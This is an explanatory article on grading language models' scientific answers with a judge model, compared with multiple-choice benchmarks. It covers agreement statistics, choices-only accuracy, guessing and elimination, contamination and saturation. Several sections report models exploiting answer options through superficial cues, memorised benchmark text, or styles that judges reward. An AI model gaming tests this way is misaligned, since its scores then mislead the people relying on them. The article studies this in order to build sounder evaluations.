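# Grading open-ended scientific reasoning with a language model as judge, compared with multiple-choice benchmarks

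## Judge models, kinds of grading and measures of agreement

In judge-model grading, or "LLM-as-a-judge", one language model (the judge) marks the written answers of another (the candidate). Researchers use this method when they want the candidate to work out an answer and write it in its own words, because simple programs mark free text badly and expert graders are slow and expensive. The usual alternative is a multiple-choice test, where the candidate picks a letter and a program compares it with the answer key, which leaves little room for grading errors. A judge model can misgrade any answer, so a judged score reflects the judge's errors as well as the candidate's.

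### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that every model gets the same questions, and the questions and correct answers don't change for years. A static benchmark can become less useful because models reach the top of the scale or developers tune their models to the questions. Dynamic benchmarks avoid this by having people continually supply new questions.

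Exam-derived benchmarks take their questions from tests meant for people. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known one, MMLU. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions, in 57 subjects, from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, used for admission to American graduate schools, and for the United States medical licensing exam. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing and the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts.

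GPQA is an exam-style benchmark of 448 four-option questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them for the benchmark and tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field score 65%. Skilled people from outside the field score 34%, after spending more than half an hour on average with web access. The hardest part, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. The leaderboard on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page showed a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs new models on it.

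### Kinds of grading

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to a question's set of correct answers. For most scientific questions this set is enormous, because a fact can be worded in many ways and a formula has endless equivalent forms. A multiple-choice question reduces the set to one option and places it among wrong options, called distractors, which can reveal the right option even to a model that never sees the question. Other kinds of grading let the model answer freely and differ in what information they give the grader.

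| Kind of grading | What the grader has | What it asks of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Option key | The letter of the correct option | Check that the candidate chose that letter |
| Rule-based check | A reference answer and a program | Apply fixed rules to decide whether two expressions are equal |
| Answer matching | The question and a reference answer | Decide whether a free answer is equivalent to the reference |
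| Rubric scoring | A list of criteria with points, written for that question | Decide which criteria the answer meets |
| Reference-free judging | The question alone | Decide whether the answer is correct |
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two answers | Decide which answer is better, or declare a tie |

Even multiple-choice grading needs a way to identify the letter the model chose. Hendrycks and colleagues took the one of the four letters to which the model assigned the highest probability. Vals AI lets the model reason at length and then searches its text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". Rule-based checks can also grade some answers that aren't letters. MATH-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical expressions, can accept 1/2 where the reference answer is 0.5, but it can't grade an answer written in sentences.

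In both answer matching and reference-free judging, a language model reads a free answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect", but the instructions differ considerably. For answer matching, Chandak and colleagues tell the judge that it need not assess correctness. The response has to cover everything in the reference answer, in any words; it may be more specific ("Labrador" where the reference has "dog"), and a number must fall within 1%. Their reference-free prompt asks the judge for a verdict to the best of its knowledge. A judge with a reference can therefore grade an answer to a question it could not solve, whereas a judge without one more or less has to know the solution. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) also note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that reference-free judging does poorly in fields where the judge lacks knowledge. Reference-free judging is sometimes the better method. If the task is to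 draw any network that contains a loop, checking for a loop is easy, while comparing the drawing with a reference drawing is harder and irrelevant to the task.

A rubric suits long answers, where several things can be right or wrong. For a question about a satellite losing height, the rubric might give one point for the correct energy equation, two for the drag term and one for the final altitude. Whoever runs the test can report the share of points earned, or count an answer as a success if its share is above a set pass threshold.

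Pairwise comparison only ranks answers, so the better of two may still be wrong. The judgments may also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

Whatever the format, most judges work from a fixed set of material. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the answer, C is everything supplied with it (question, reference, rubric, examples) and ŷ is the verdict. Some newer judges can also run code or look up a source before they decide. A judge that can't do this has only C and its training to rely on, which matters when a scientific claim depends on a paper that C doesn't include.

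### Where judge models came from

People were the first to grade open-ended text. According to You and colleagues, the cheap substitutes that came next compared strings. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, while BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a translation or summary shares with a reference text. All of these methods give a correct answer a lower score if its wording differs from the reference.

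Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using a language model as a grader in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from travel writing and roleplay to mathematics and science. They also set up Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models any question and vote for the better reply. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-repeated figure of "over 80%" agreement comes from these results.

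The 85% figure is based on 859 of 1,343 comparisons because it leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With those included, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and people and to 63% among people, while two random graders would agree 33% of the time. On either count, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which is a fair result for general chat.

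Agreement with human votes can validate a judge of travel blogs, where the test sets out to measure preference, but not a judge of scientific reasoning. A derivation is right or wrong whatever the graders prefer, and two graders who both favour long, confident answers can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers from two weaker models to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had produced independently beforehand cut them to 3. So GPT-4, which had matched human votes well, sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve when asked separately. Twenty trials is a tiny sample, but another of their results points the same way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter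 model on about 3,000 good conversations, and its MT-Bench score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The model had learned a style that GPT-4 rewards but gained very little knowledge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports more generally that judges' preferences correlate closely with people's preferences but only weakly with scores on static benchmarks.

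*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judge models could identify the correct answer in 350 pairs, each with one objectively correct answer and one wrong one. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so style offered few clues, and the judge had to favour the correct one consistently when the order changed. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% with a better one, which Tan and colleagues describe as slightly better than guessing. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting, scored 81%. Much stronger judge models are now available, and these percentages don't show how well they would perform. The method is still the right one because the correctness of the answers is established independently of the judge.

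### Measures of agreement

In most of science nobody can settle correctness by running a program, and the nearest thing is an expert's grade. A calibration set is a collection of answers that both experts and the judge have graded. (Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call it a golden set.) Suppose it holds 100 answers, and the grades fall like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
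|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Expert fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. Here it is (72 + 12) / 100, or 84%. This is close to the median of 83% that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found across 13 studies comparing judges with experts, in which agreement ranged from 66% to 96%.

Percent agreement is also a poor guide to a judge's quality. Chandak and colleagues point out that if 70% of answers are correct, a grader that always answers "correct" will agree with the expert 70% of the time. In the table above, such a grader would score 80%, only four points below the judge.

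Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 72 of 80, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 12 of 20, or 0.60. The judge accepts the other 8, so 40% of the wrong answers are false positives.

The judge's overall score for this candidate is nonetheless exactly right. It passes 80 answers and so does the expert, because the 8 false positives happen to cancel the 8 correct answers that it rejected. With a weaker candidate they would not cancel. Collot and colleagues give the relation, with x as the true share of correct answers:

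judged score = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

If only 30% of a candidate's answers are correct and the judge's two rates stay the same, the judged score is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 55%. The two candidates' true scores differ by 50 points, but their judged scores differ by 25. The judged gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.50 here. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (0.75 here), which ranks judges in the same order as J.

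Chance-corrected agreement compresses the table into one number in another way, by asking how far two graders agree beyond what luck would produce. Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa share a formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For pi, chance agreement is calculated from the average of the two graders' pass rates. Both graders pass 80% of answers, so by chance they would both pass an answer with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Observed agreement is 0.84, so pi is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

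Kappa multiplies the two graders' pass rates instead of averaging them. When the pass rates are equal, as in the table, kappa and pi are the same. When they differ, kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement allows for the difference. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, prefer pi because they think the measure should penalize a judge that passes too many answers. The rubber stamp gets a kappa of 0 and a pi of −0.11. For a reasonable judge the two are usually close, and which one a paper reports matters less than whether it reports either. Thakur and colleagues had 13 judges grade nine models on 400 trivia questions. Judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still give a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one, while judges with pi above 0.80 stayed within about 5 points.

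Pi and kappa, however, depend on the share of correct answers. If the same judge, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.60, grades 1,000 answers of which 950 are correct, raw agreement rises to 88.5% but pi falls to 0.28. Pi values are therefore hard to compare between candidates of very different strength. A change in the kind of answer can lower agreement even more, and that drop reflects worse grading. In the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts and 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

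Many rubrics give a score on a scale, where a small disagreement should count for less than a large one. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a four-level disagreement on a five-level scale counts sixteen times as much as a one-level disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports both exact agreement and weighted kappa for a five-level score of a proposed law's structure. The judge and experts gave the same score only 66.7% of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 that the experts reached with one another.

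Correlation is an even looser measure of agreement. Pearson's r measures how nearly the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the expert's, and it ignores any constant shift. If the expert gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points and the judge gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, r is 1 even though every score is 2 points too high. Rank correlation compares only the order. In the trivia study, a crude check for whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response had a pi of just 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. A buyer could use such a grader to choose the better model, but not to estimate how often that model is right.

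Collot and colleagues object to all agreement measures because a judge should be accurate, and agreement only shows that it resembles another grader. They are right wherever the expert's grade can be treated as correct. On harder material, experts disagree among themselves, so it makes sense to compare the judge's agreement with them to their agreement with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does this by requiring first a high correlation with the human scores and then a kappa close to the human average of 0.801.

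Even a good kappa does not show whether a judge tends to be too strict or too lenient. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which grades legal research, chose GPT-5.4 as its judge, with a kappa of 0.715, over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest kappa at 0.726. The stricter judges, including Gemini, wrongly failed more than three rubric items for each one they wrongly passed, while the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 to 1. An answer succeeds only if it meets every item in its rubric, so errors in one direction accumulate across items. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items, compared with 67.7% for the expert majority.

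## Deciding whether multiple choice is enough

Multiple choice avoids almost all judge errors, so anyone planning to grade free answers should first ask whether multiple choice would be enough. That depends on how much the options help the candidate. They allow lucky guesses, whose effect on scores is easy to calculate. They also contain useful information, which on some scientific tests raises scores more than lucky guesses do.

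### Producing an answer and picking one out

Chandak and colleagues formalize the difference between open-ended and multiple-choice tests. Let Q be a question, S the set of all finite texts, and A_Q the part of S that answers Q correctly. In an open-ended test, a candidate model F reads Q and writes a response R = F(Q), and the grader must decide whether R is in A_Q. A multiple-choice test also gives the candidate one correct answer a from A_Q and n distractors w₁ … wₙ from outside it. The response is then F(Q, {a, w₁, …, wₙ}), and it earns the point only if it equals a.

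The options change the candidate's task as well as the grader's. The candidate only has to distinguish a from a few distractors, knowing that exactly one option is correct, rather than find a member of A_Q among all possible texts. It can do this using any property that a has and the distractors lack, even one unrelated to Q.

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of picking an option, verifying an answer and producing one by asking whether a perfect solver of one task could also do another. A perfect verifier, which can tell whether any given answer is correct, could pass every multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. A perfect option-picker could not verify answers, because it relies on the guarantee that one option is right. Picking is therefore easier than verifying. Producing an answer can be harder than verifying one, especially when only one answer is correct.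 The gap between picking and producing is large in practice. On MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version of MMLU, and on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters appear close to the ceiling when given options. Without options, even the 32-billion-parameter models score only about 60%.

### Choices-only accuracy

Choices-only accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly when given the options but not the question. To measure it, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's training questions or, where there were none, on a random half of the test questions, and tested it on questions not used in training.

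| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

To make tests with different numbers of options comparable, the last column uses the formula (kA − 1)/(k − 1), where A is accuracy and k is the number of options. The formula comes from *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025). Guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100%.

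MMLU-Pro's options give away the correct answer more than MMLU's do, although MMLU-Pro was meant to be the harder test. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from the correct one. SuperGPQA, which extends the GPQA format to 285 graduate subjects, was also made with a language model's help. Some of the giveaways are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components a bacterial cell lacks, and the correct option is much longer than the other nine. Another asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume reversibly at constant temperature. Nine options end in "J/K", while the correct one is "0" with no unit.

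None of this proves that models use such shortcuts when they can read the question. Google's Gemma 3 27B was given the entropy question with all ten options, and it didn't pick the odd one out. It calculated the change for the gas alone, 2.88 J/K, left out the equal loss from the surroundings, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. The fine-tuned classifier had thousands of examples from which to learn what correct options look like. Without that training, the same Qwen3-4B gets 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, not 41%. Choices-only accuracy measures how much the options reveal about the answer, but a model that can also read the question may not use that information.

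A model that chooses correctly without seeing the question may still be using relevant knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All the models beat guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated options that were false in themselves, or tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, the inferred question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose correctly, and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. Working back from four options to the question takes real knowledge. Balepur and colleagues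 can't rule out that memory of the benchmark explains some of this success, though no inferred question matched the original word for word.

Test writers can also learn what to fix by reading the traces. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle, which was wrong.

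### Elimination and guessing in a long derivation

Options do the most damage in questions that take several steps to solve. Suppose two weights m₁ > m₂ hang from a string over a pulley of radius R and moment of inertia I, and the string doesn't slip. The question asks for their acceleration:

- (A) (m₁ − m₂)g / (m₁ + m₂ + I/R²)
- (B) (m₁ − m₂)g / (m₁ + m₂ + I)
- (C) (m₁ + m₂)g / (m₁ − m₂ + I/R²)
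- (D) (m₁ − m₂)g / (m₁ + m₂ − I/R²)

A full solution needs an equation of motion for each weight, another for the rotation of the pulley, the condition relating the string's acceleration to the pulley's, and the algebra to remove the two unknown tensions. A solver who is given the options can skip all of this and find the answer by elimination. Option B adds a mass to a moment of inertia, so its units are wrong. Equal weights should balance, but C gives them a nonzero acceleration. D becomes negative when the pulley is very heavy, which would mean the heavier weight rises, so only A is left.

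Published benchmarks contain questions like this. In the GPQA prompt that Vals AI prints, two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart clearly, from 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The intended solution uses the uncertainty principle to show that the shorter-lived state has an energy spread of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. But a wider gap is always easier to resolve, so if any option works, the largest one does. Since only one option can be correct, it must be 10⁻⁴.

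Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. If a derivation has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it guesses at random among four options whenever it fails, it scores about 70% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25). If it can first eliminate two wrong options, it scores about 80%.

Blind guessing also narrows the gap between models' scores, as would a judge that accepted every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. A model with 90% reliability per step completes 35% of the derivations, 25 points fewer than the 95% model, but with guessing it scores 51%, only 19 points below the 95% model's 70%. The rescaling formula corrects exactly for blind guessing, turning 70% back into 60%, but it can't correct for elimination. Applied to the 80% score, it gives 73%, which is still 13 points too high.

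A letter also carries little information about the reasoning behind it. A model that picks D may have made a sign error in the pulley equation or guessed, and one that picks A may have derived the formula or merely checked the units. To address this, *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) has a judge model grade each GPQA Diamond response twice, once for the option and once for the reasoning. The judge's instructions count eliminating options without support as a reasoning failure, even if the chosen option is correct. This recovers the missing information but requires the judge that multiple choice was meant to avoid.

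### Scores with and without options

The direct way to measure how much the options help is to remove them. Chandak and colleagues did this with the hardest level of MATH, where a program can check free answers reliably. For each question, they compared whether Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct option with whether it could write the correct answer. Agreement between the two, measured by Scott's pi, was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option but could not write the correct answer. In another version of the test, the model saw one option at a time and judged whether it was true. It scored about 50%, close to its free-answer score of about 52%, but pi was still only 0.43 because many of the questions it got right were ones it could not answer freely.

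On GPQA Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20% across the tested models when the answer options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. These results cover only the 126 of 198 questions that still made sense and had a single correct answer without options. The filter matters because a question that asks "which of the following" can't be answered without the options, so part of the drop on an unfiltered set would come from unsuitable questions.

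Two later studies repeated the comparison with newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA Diamond and had a panel of five judge models grade the answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) did the same with three sets of medical exam questions and twelve models. The third column below shows what the free-answer score would be if the model guessed at random among four options whenever it failed.

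| Test | Without options | With blind guessing added | With options | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, mean of 11 models | 51% | 63% | 66% | 3 points |
| GPQA Diamond, best score | 77% | 83% | 91% | 8 points |
| Medical exams, mean of 12 models | 51% | 63% | 82% | 19 points |

Luck explains most of the average drop on GPQA Diamond but much less of the drop on the medical questions. One reason may be that GPQA includes deliberate safeguards against choices-only shortcuts. Medical questions also often describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, and recognizing a disease in a list is much easier than thinking of it. The part of the drop that luck doesn't explain is only an estimate, since underspecified questions and overly strict judges would both lower the free-answer score.

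Raman and colleagues ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied whether a model saw the options before it reasoned, after it reasoned, or never. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason with the options in view than when they had to answer freely. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. A model that makes a small slip can still be right by picking the option closest to its result, as Gemma did, but reasoning models did this in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without. Part of the 30 to 40 points may come from the grading, because Raman and colleagues graded free answers with fixed rules, which can reject a correct answer for its wording.

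Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-answer performance if the model did all its reasoning before it saw the options and then chose a letter immediately. This method works for models that can answer in a single token, but most reasoning models can't be stopped from reasoning again once they see the options.

Raman and colleagues tested how much models' scores depend on the correct answer being among the options. In a quarter of the four-option questions, they replaced the correct answer with "No other option is correct". In the rest, they replaced a wrong option with the same phrase. Most models' scores fell, by 2 to 15 points. When the correct answer was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the phrase 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. It rarely chose the phrase when the correct answer was present, so it was not choosing the phrase indiscriminately.

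Harder distractors are a popular remedy, but the evidence on them conflicts. Chandak and colleagues found that correct and incorrect options were easier to tell apart in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, while Raman and colleagues found that the MMLU-Pro options were harder for nearly all non-reasoning models to exploit. The difference in methods probably explains this. A fine-tuned classifier can learn patterns in model-written distractors, whereas a model that is only shown the options has to find those patterns without such training. The fine-tuned result is more worrying for a test that developers may train on.

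Reasoning does more than help models exploit the options. Balepur and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of them when the model had the question, but in only 15 when it had just the options. Options can also lower performance. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did substantially better on a test of tracking who believes what after the experimenters removed the options. With options, the models had tended to abandon step-by-step deduction and look for reasons to support one choice or another. A multiple-choice score is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on how well a model can do without options.

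### Contamination and saturation

Other faults that people blame on multiple choice belong to static benchmarks of any format.

Contamination means that benchmark questions are in a model's training data, so the model may have memorized the answers. One test hides a wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so a model that reproduces it was probably trained on it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tried this on 513 MMLU questions with six frontier models and flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, where random guessing would give about 5%. Most of the models were also less accurate when the questions were worded less directly.

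The 72.5% is probably too high as an estimate of memorized questions. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the hidden options but showed no exact recall in a stricter version of the test. Models can also guess a missing option from the pattern of the others. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) suggests this may have happened with some questions its own system had just generated, which no model could have memorized. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 filled in far fewer missing options in those questions than in MMLU-Pro's machine-learning questions, so memory does seem to play a part.

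For GPQA Diamond, some evidence suggests that models have not mainly memorized the answers. *VeRA* (2026) generated 871 variants of the benchmark's 198 questions, and sixteen models averaged 79.42% on the variants and 79.27% on the originals. If the models had relied mainly on memorization, the variants should have been harder for them. The result is only suggestive, because language models validated the new answer keys, and *VeRA* doesn't treat it as a test of familiarity.

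Contamination can also distort comparisons between the two formats. A model that has memorized the text of the correct option may recognize it in a list but fail to produce it when the options are removed. Part of the resulting drop in score could therefore come from losing an advantage that the model would not have had on new multiple-choice questions.

A user can check for exposure by searching the web. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches for each question together with its answer, then uses a language model to check whether the results contain the item itself, not just the relevant knowledge. A stronger defence is to keep questions private. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 700 free-answer science problems, published 160 and held back the rest to track contamination of the published set. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks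 models, doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40%.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the top that they no longer separate good models. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA two years after GPT-4 scored 39%, and Wang and colleagues put the expert baseline at 70%. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is now 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which missed about seven of 198 questions. On Vals AI's final list, 26 models score above 90%, and the first and last of them are only ten or eleven questions apart. With 198 questions, a score near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so much of the order among those models is noise. MMLU-Pro is also saturated. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on it, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists both tests as legacy evaluations.

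Requiring models to write their own answers does not prevent a benchmark from saturating. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems without answer choices, the best score rose from about 5% at its release in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds to 98%. The test saturated in about 14 months, less time than GPQA took.

The format does affect what saturation means. A model that gets nearly everything right on FrontierMath Tier 4 can produce the answers, while the best GPQA Diamond score in the 2026 comparison fell from 91% to 77% without options. Removing the options can therefore keep an old test useful for a few more years. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes a way to do something similar without a judge. It merges the options from many questions into one pool and has the model assign an answer to each question.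 Experimenters can also delete some correct answers from the pool and count how often the model still answers those questions.

### The case for multiple choice

The best argument for multiple choice is that different people get nearly the same result. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its reruns. For seven models, including Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the two scores differed by at most 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A judged score would also depend on the judge model and prompt each side used.

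Extracting the answer letter can still fail. Epoch AI gives no credit when a response isn't in the required form, and some models have scored below random guessing as a result. These errors are easy to find and fix by reading a few failed responses, but a judge's errors are harder to spot because each one comes with a plausible verdict.

Multiple choice is also hard to game. A language model judge might accept a vague answer, or a response that gives two answers, but a program that compares a letter with a key won't. Chandak and colleagues want the field to move to free answers, but still suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside them. If a model does very well only when another model grades it, something is probably wrong.

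Multiple choice can also cover a wider range of subjects, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. When Chandak and colleagues removed the questions that couldn't be answered without their options, they lost more than half of the data. The losses were greatest in law, psychology and history, because many questions in those subjects require choosing the best of several defensible answers. A free-answer version of such a benchmark therefore tests a different and more technical mix of subjects.

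Cost is a poor reason to choose multiple choice. Models write longer responses when they see options, because they often solve the problem, fail to find their answer in the list, and start again or go through the options one by one. Chandak and colleagues found that, across 17 models, generating free answers and grading them with a judge cost no more in total than multiple choice. Multiple choice also doesn't reliably rank models correctly. On their filtered questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the ranking when the options were removed, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs dropped.

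### Choosing a format

Whether multiple choice is enough depends mostly on how the score will be used. If a model will sort samples into known categories or choose among listed treatments, multiple choice is the right test because the job itself involves choosing from given options. It is also good enough for catching a broken model, tracking large changes between versions during training, or reproducing someone else's reported score. If the model will have to produce a mechanism, formula or diagnosis by itself, the tester needs evidence that models that are better at choosing answers are also better at producing them.

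A small trial can show whether multiple choice is enough. Suppose a laboratory has 200 four-option questions and a candidate model that scores 82% on them. The staff remove the options, drop any question that no longer has a single clear answer, and grade the free answers by hand. If the model gets 70% right, blind guessing on the rest would raise its expected multiple-choice score to 77.5%, which is 4.5 points below its actual score. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so this gap could easily be noise, and the laboratory can keep its multiple-choice test for this purpose. If the model got only 50% of the free answers right, guessing would bring it to 62.5%, leaving a gap of almost 20 points, and the laboratory should then grade free answers. Both scores must cover the same questions, and the laboratory should repeat the trial when a new kind of model arrives, since reasoning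 models gain more from options than their predecessors did.

Multiple choice is not enough if the tester needs to know why an answer is right or where a derivation went wrong. It is also poorly suited to ranking models that all score above 90%, and a public test in any format is a poor choice if developers have had years to train on it. The replacement depends on the form of the answer. A judge can compare a number, a name or a short phrase with a reference answer, but it needs a rubric to grade an explanation or a research plan. Questions that lose their meaning without options should stay in multiple-choice form and be scored separately. Their wrong options should match the correct one in length, units and kind.

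## Grading a short answer with and without a reference

Without multiple-choice options, a grader has to decide whether the candidate's own words are equivalent to the correct answer. For numbers, names and short phrases, the best-tested method is answer matching, in which a model compares the candidate's answer with a reference. This comparison is easy enough for small, cheap models. The main weakness is that a mistake in the reference leads to a mistake in the grade.

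### The answer-matching procedure

Chandak and colleagues turned MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond into free-answer tests, and their procedure suits most multiple-choice sets:

1. Remove the options and keep the correct one as the reference answer.
2. Discard questions that no longer have one clear answer.
3. Give the candidate the bare question and have it put its final answer between markers.
4. Show the judge the question, the reference and the final answer, and ask only whether the two answers match.
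5. Record 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The score is the share of 1s.

The second step takes the most work. DeepSeek V3 first rated each of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions from 1 to 10 on how well it worked without its answer options, and about 5,500 scored 8 or more. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects. Two researchers then rated each one from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough and whether it had only one correct answer. They kept the 493 questions that scored at least 4 on both criteria from both raters. For GPQA Diamond, they skipped the automatic filter and kept 126 of the 198 questions.

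If the 800 questions are typical, little more than a quarter of MMLU-Pro is usable in this form. The usable questions lean towards science and engineering. To cover the lost subjects, a tester can rewrite their questions to be more specific or supply several reference answers for each one.

### When two answers are equivalent

A physics problem from FrontierScience shows what a matcher has to decide. Two masses, M₁ and M₂, lie a distance R apart on the x-axis of a frame that rotates with them, with their centre of mass at the origin. The task is to find where on the negative x-axis a third mass would be in equilibrium, in terms of R and α = M₂/(M₁ + M₂), to first order in α. The reference answer is x = −R(1 + 5α/12).

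| Candidate's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| −R(12 + 5α)/12 | Match | The same expression, rearranged |
| −R(1 + 0.417α) | Match | 5/12 is 0.4167 |
| −R(1 + 0.4α) | Depends on the tolerance | The coefficient is 4% too low |
| R(1 + 5α/12) | No match | Without the minus sign, the point is on the wrong side of the origin |
| R(1 − 7α/12) from M₁, on the side away from M₂ | Match | The same point, measured from M₁, which lies at −αR |
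| −R(1 + 5α/12) or −R(1 − 5α/12) | No match | The second answer contradicts the first |

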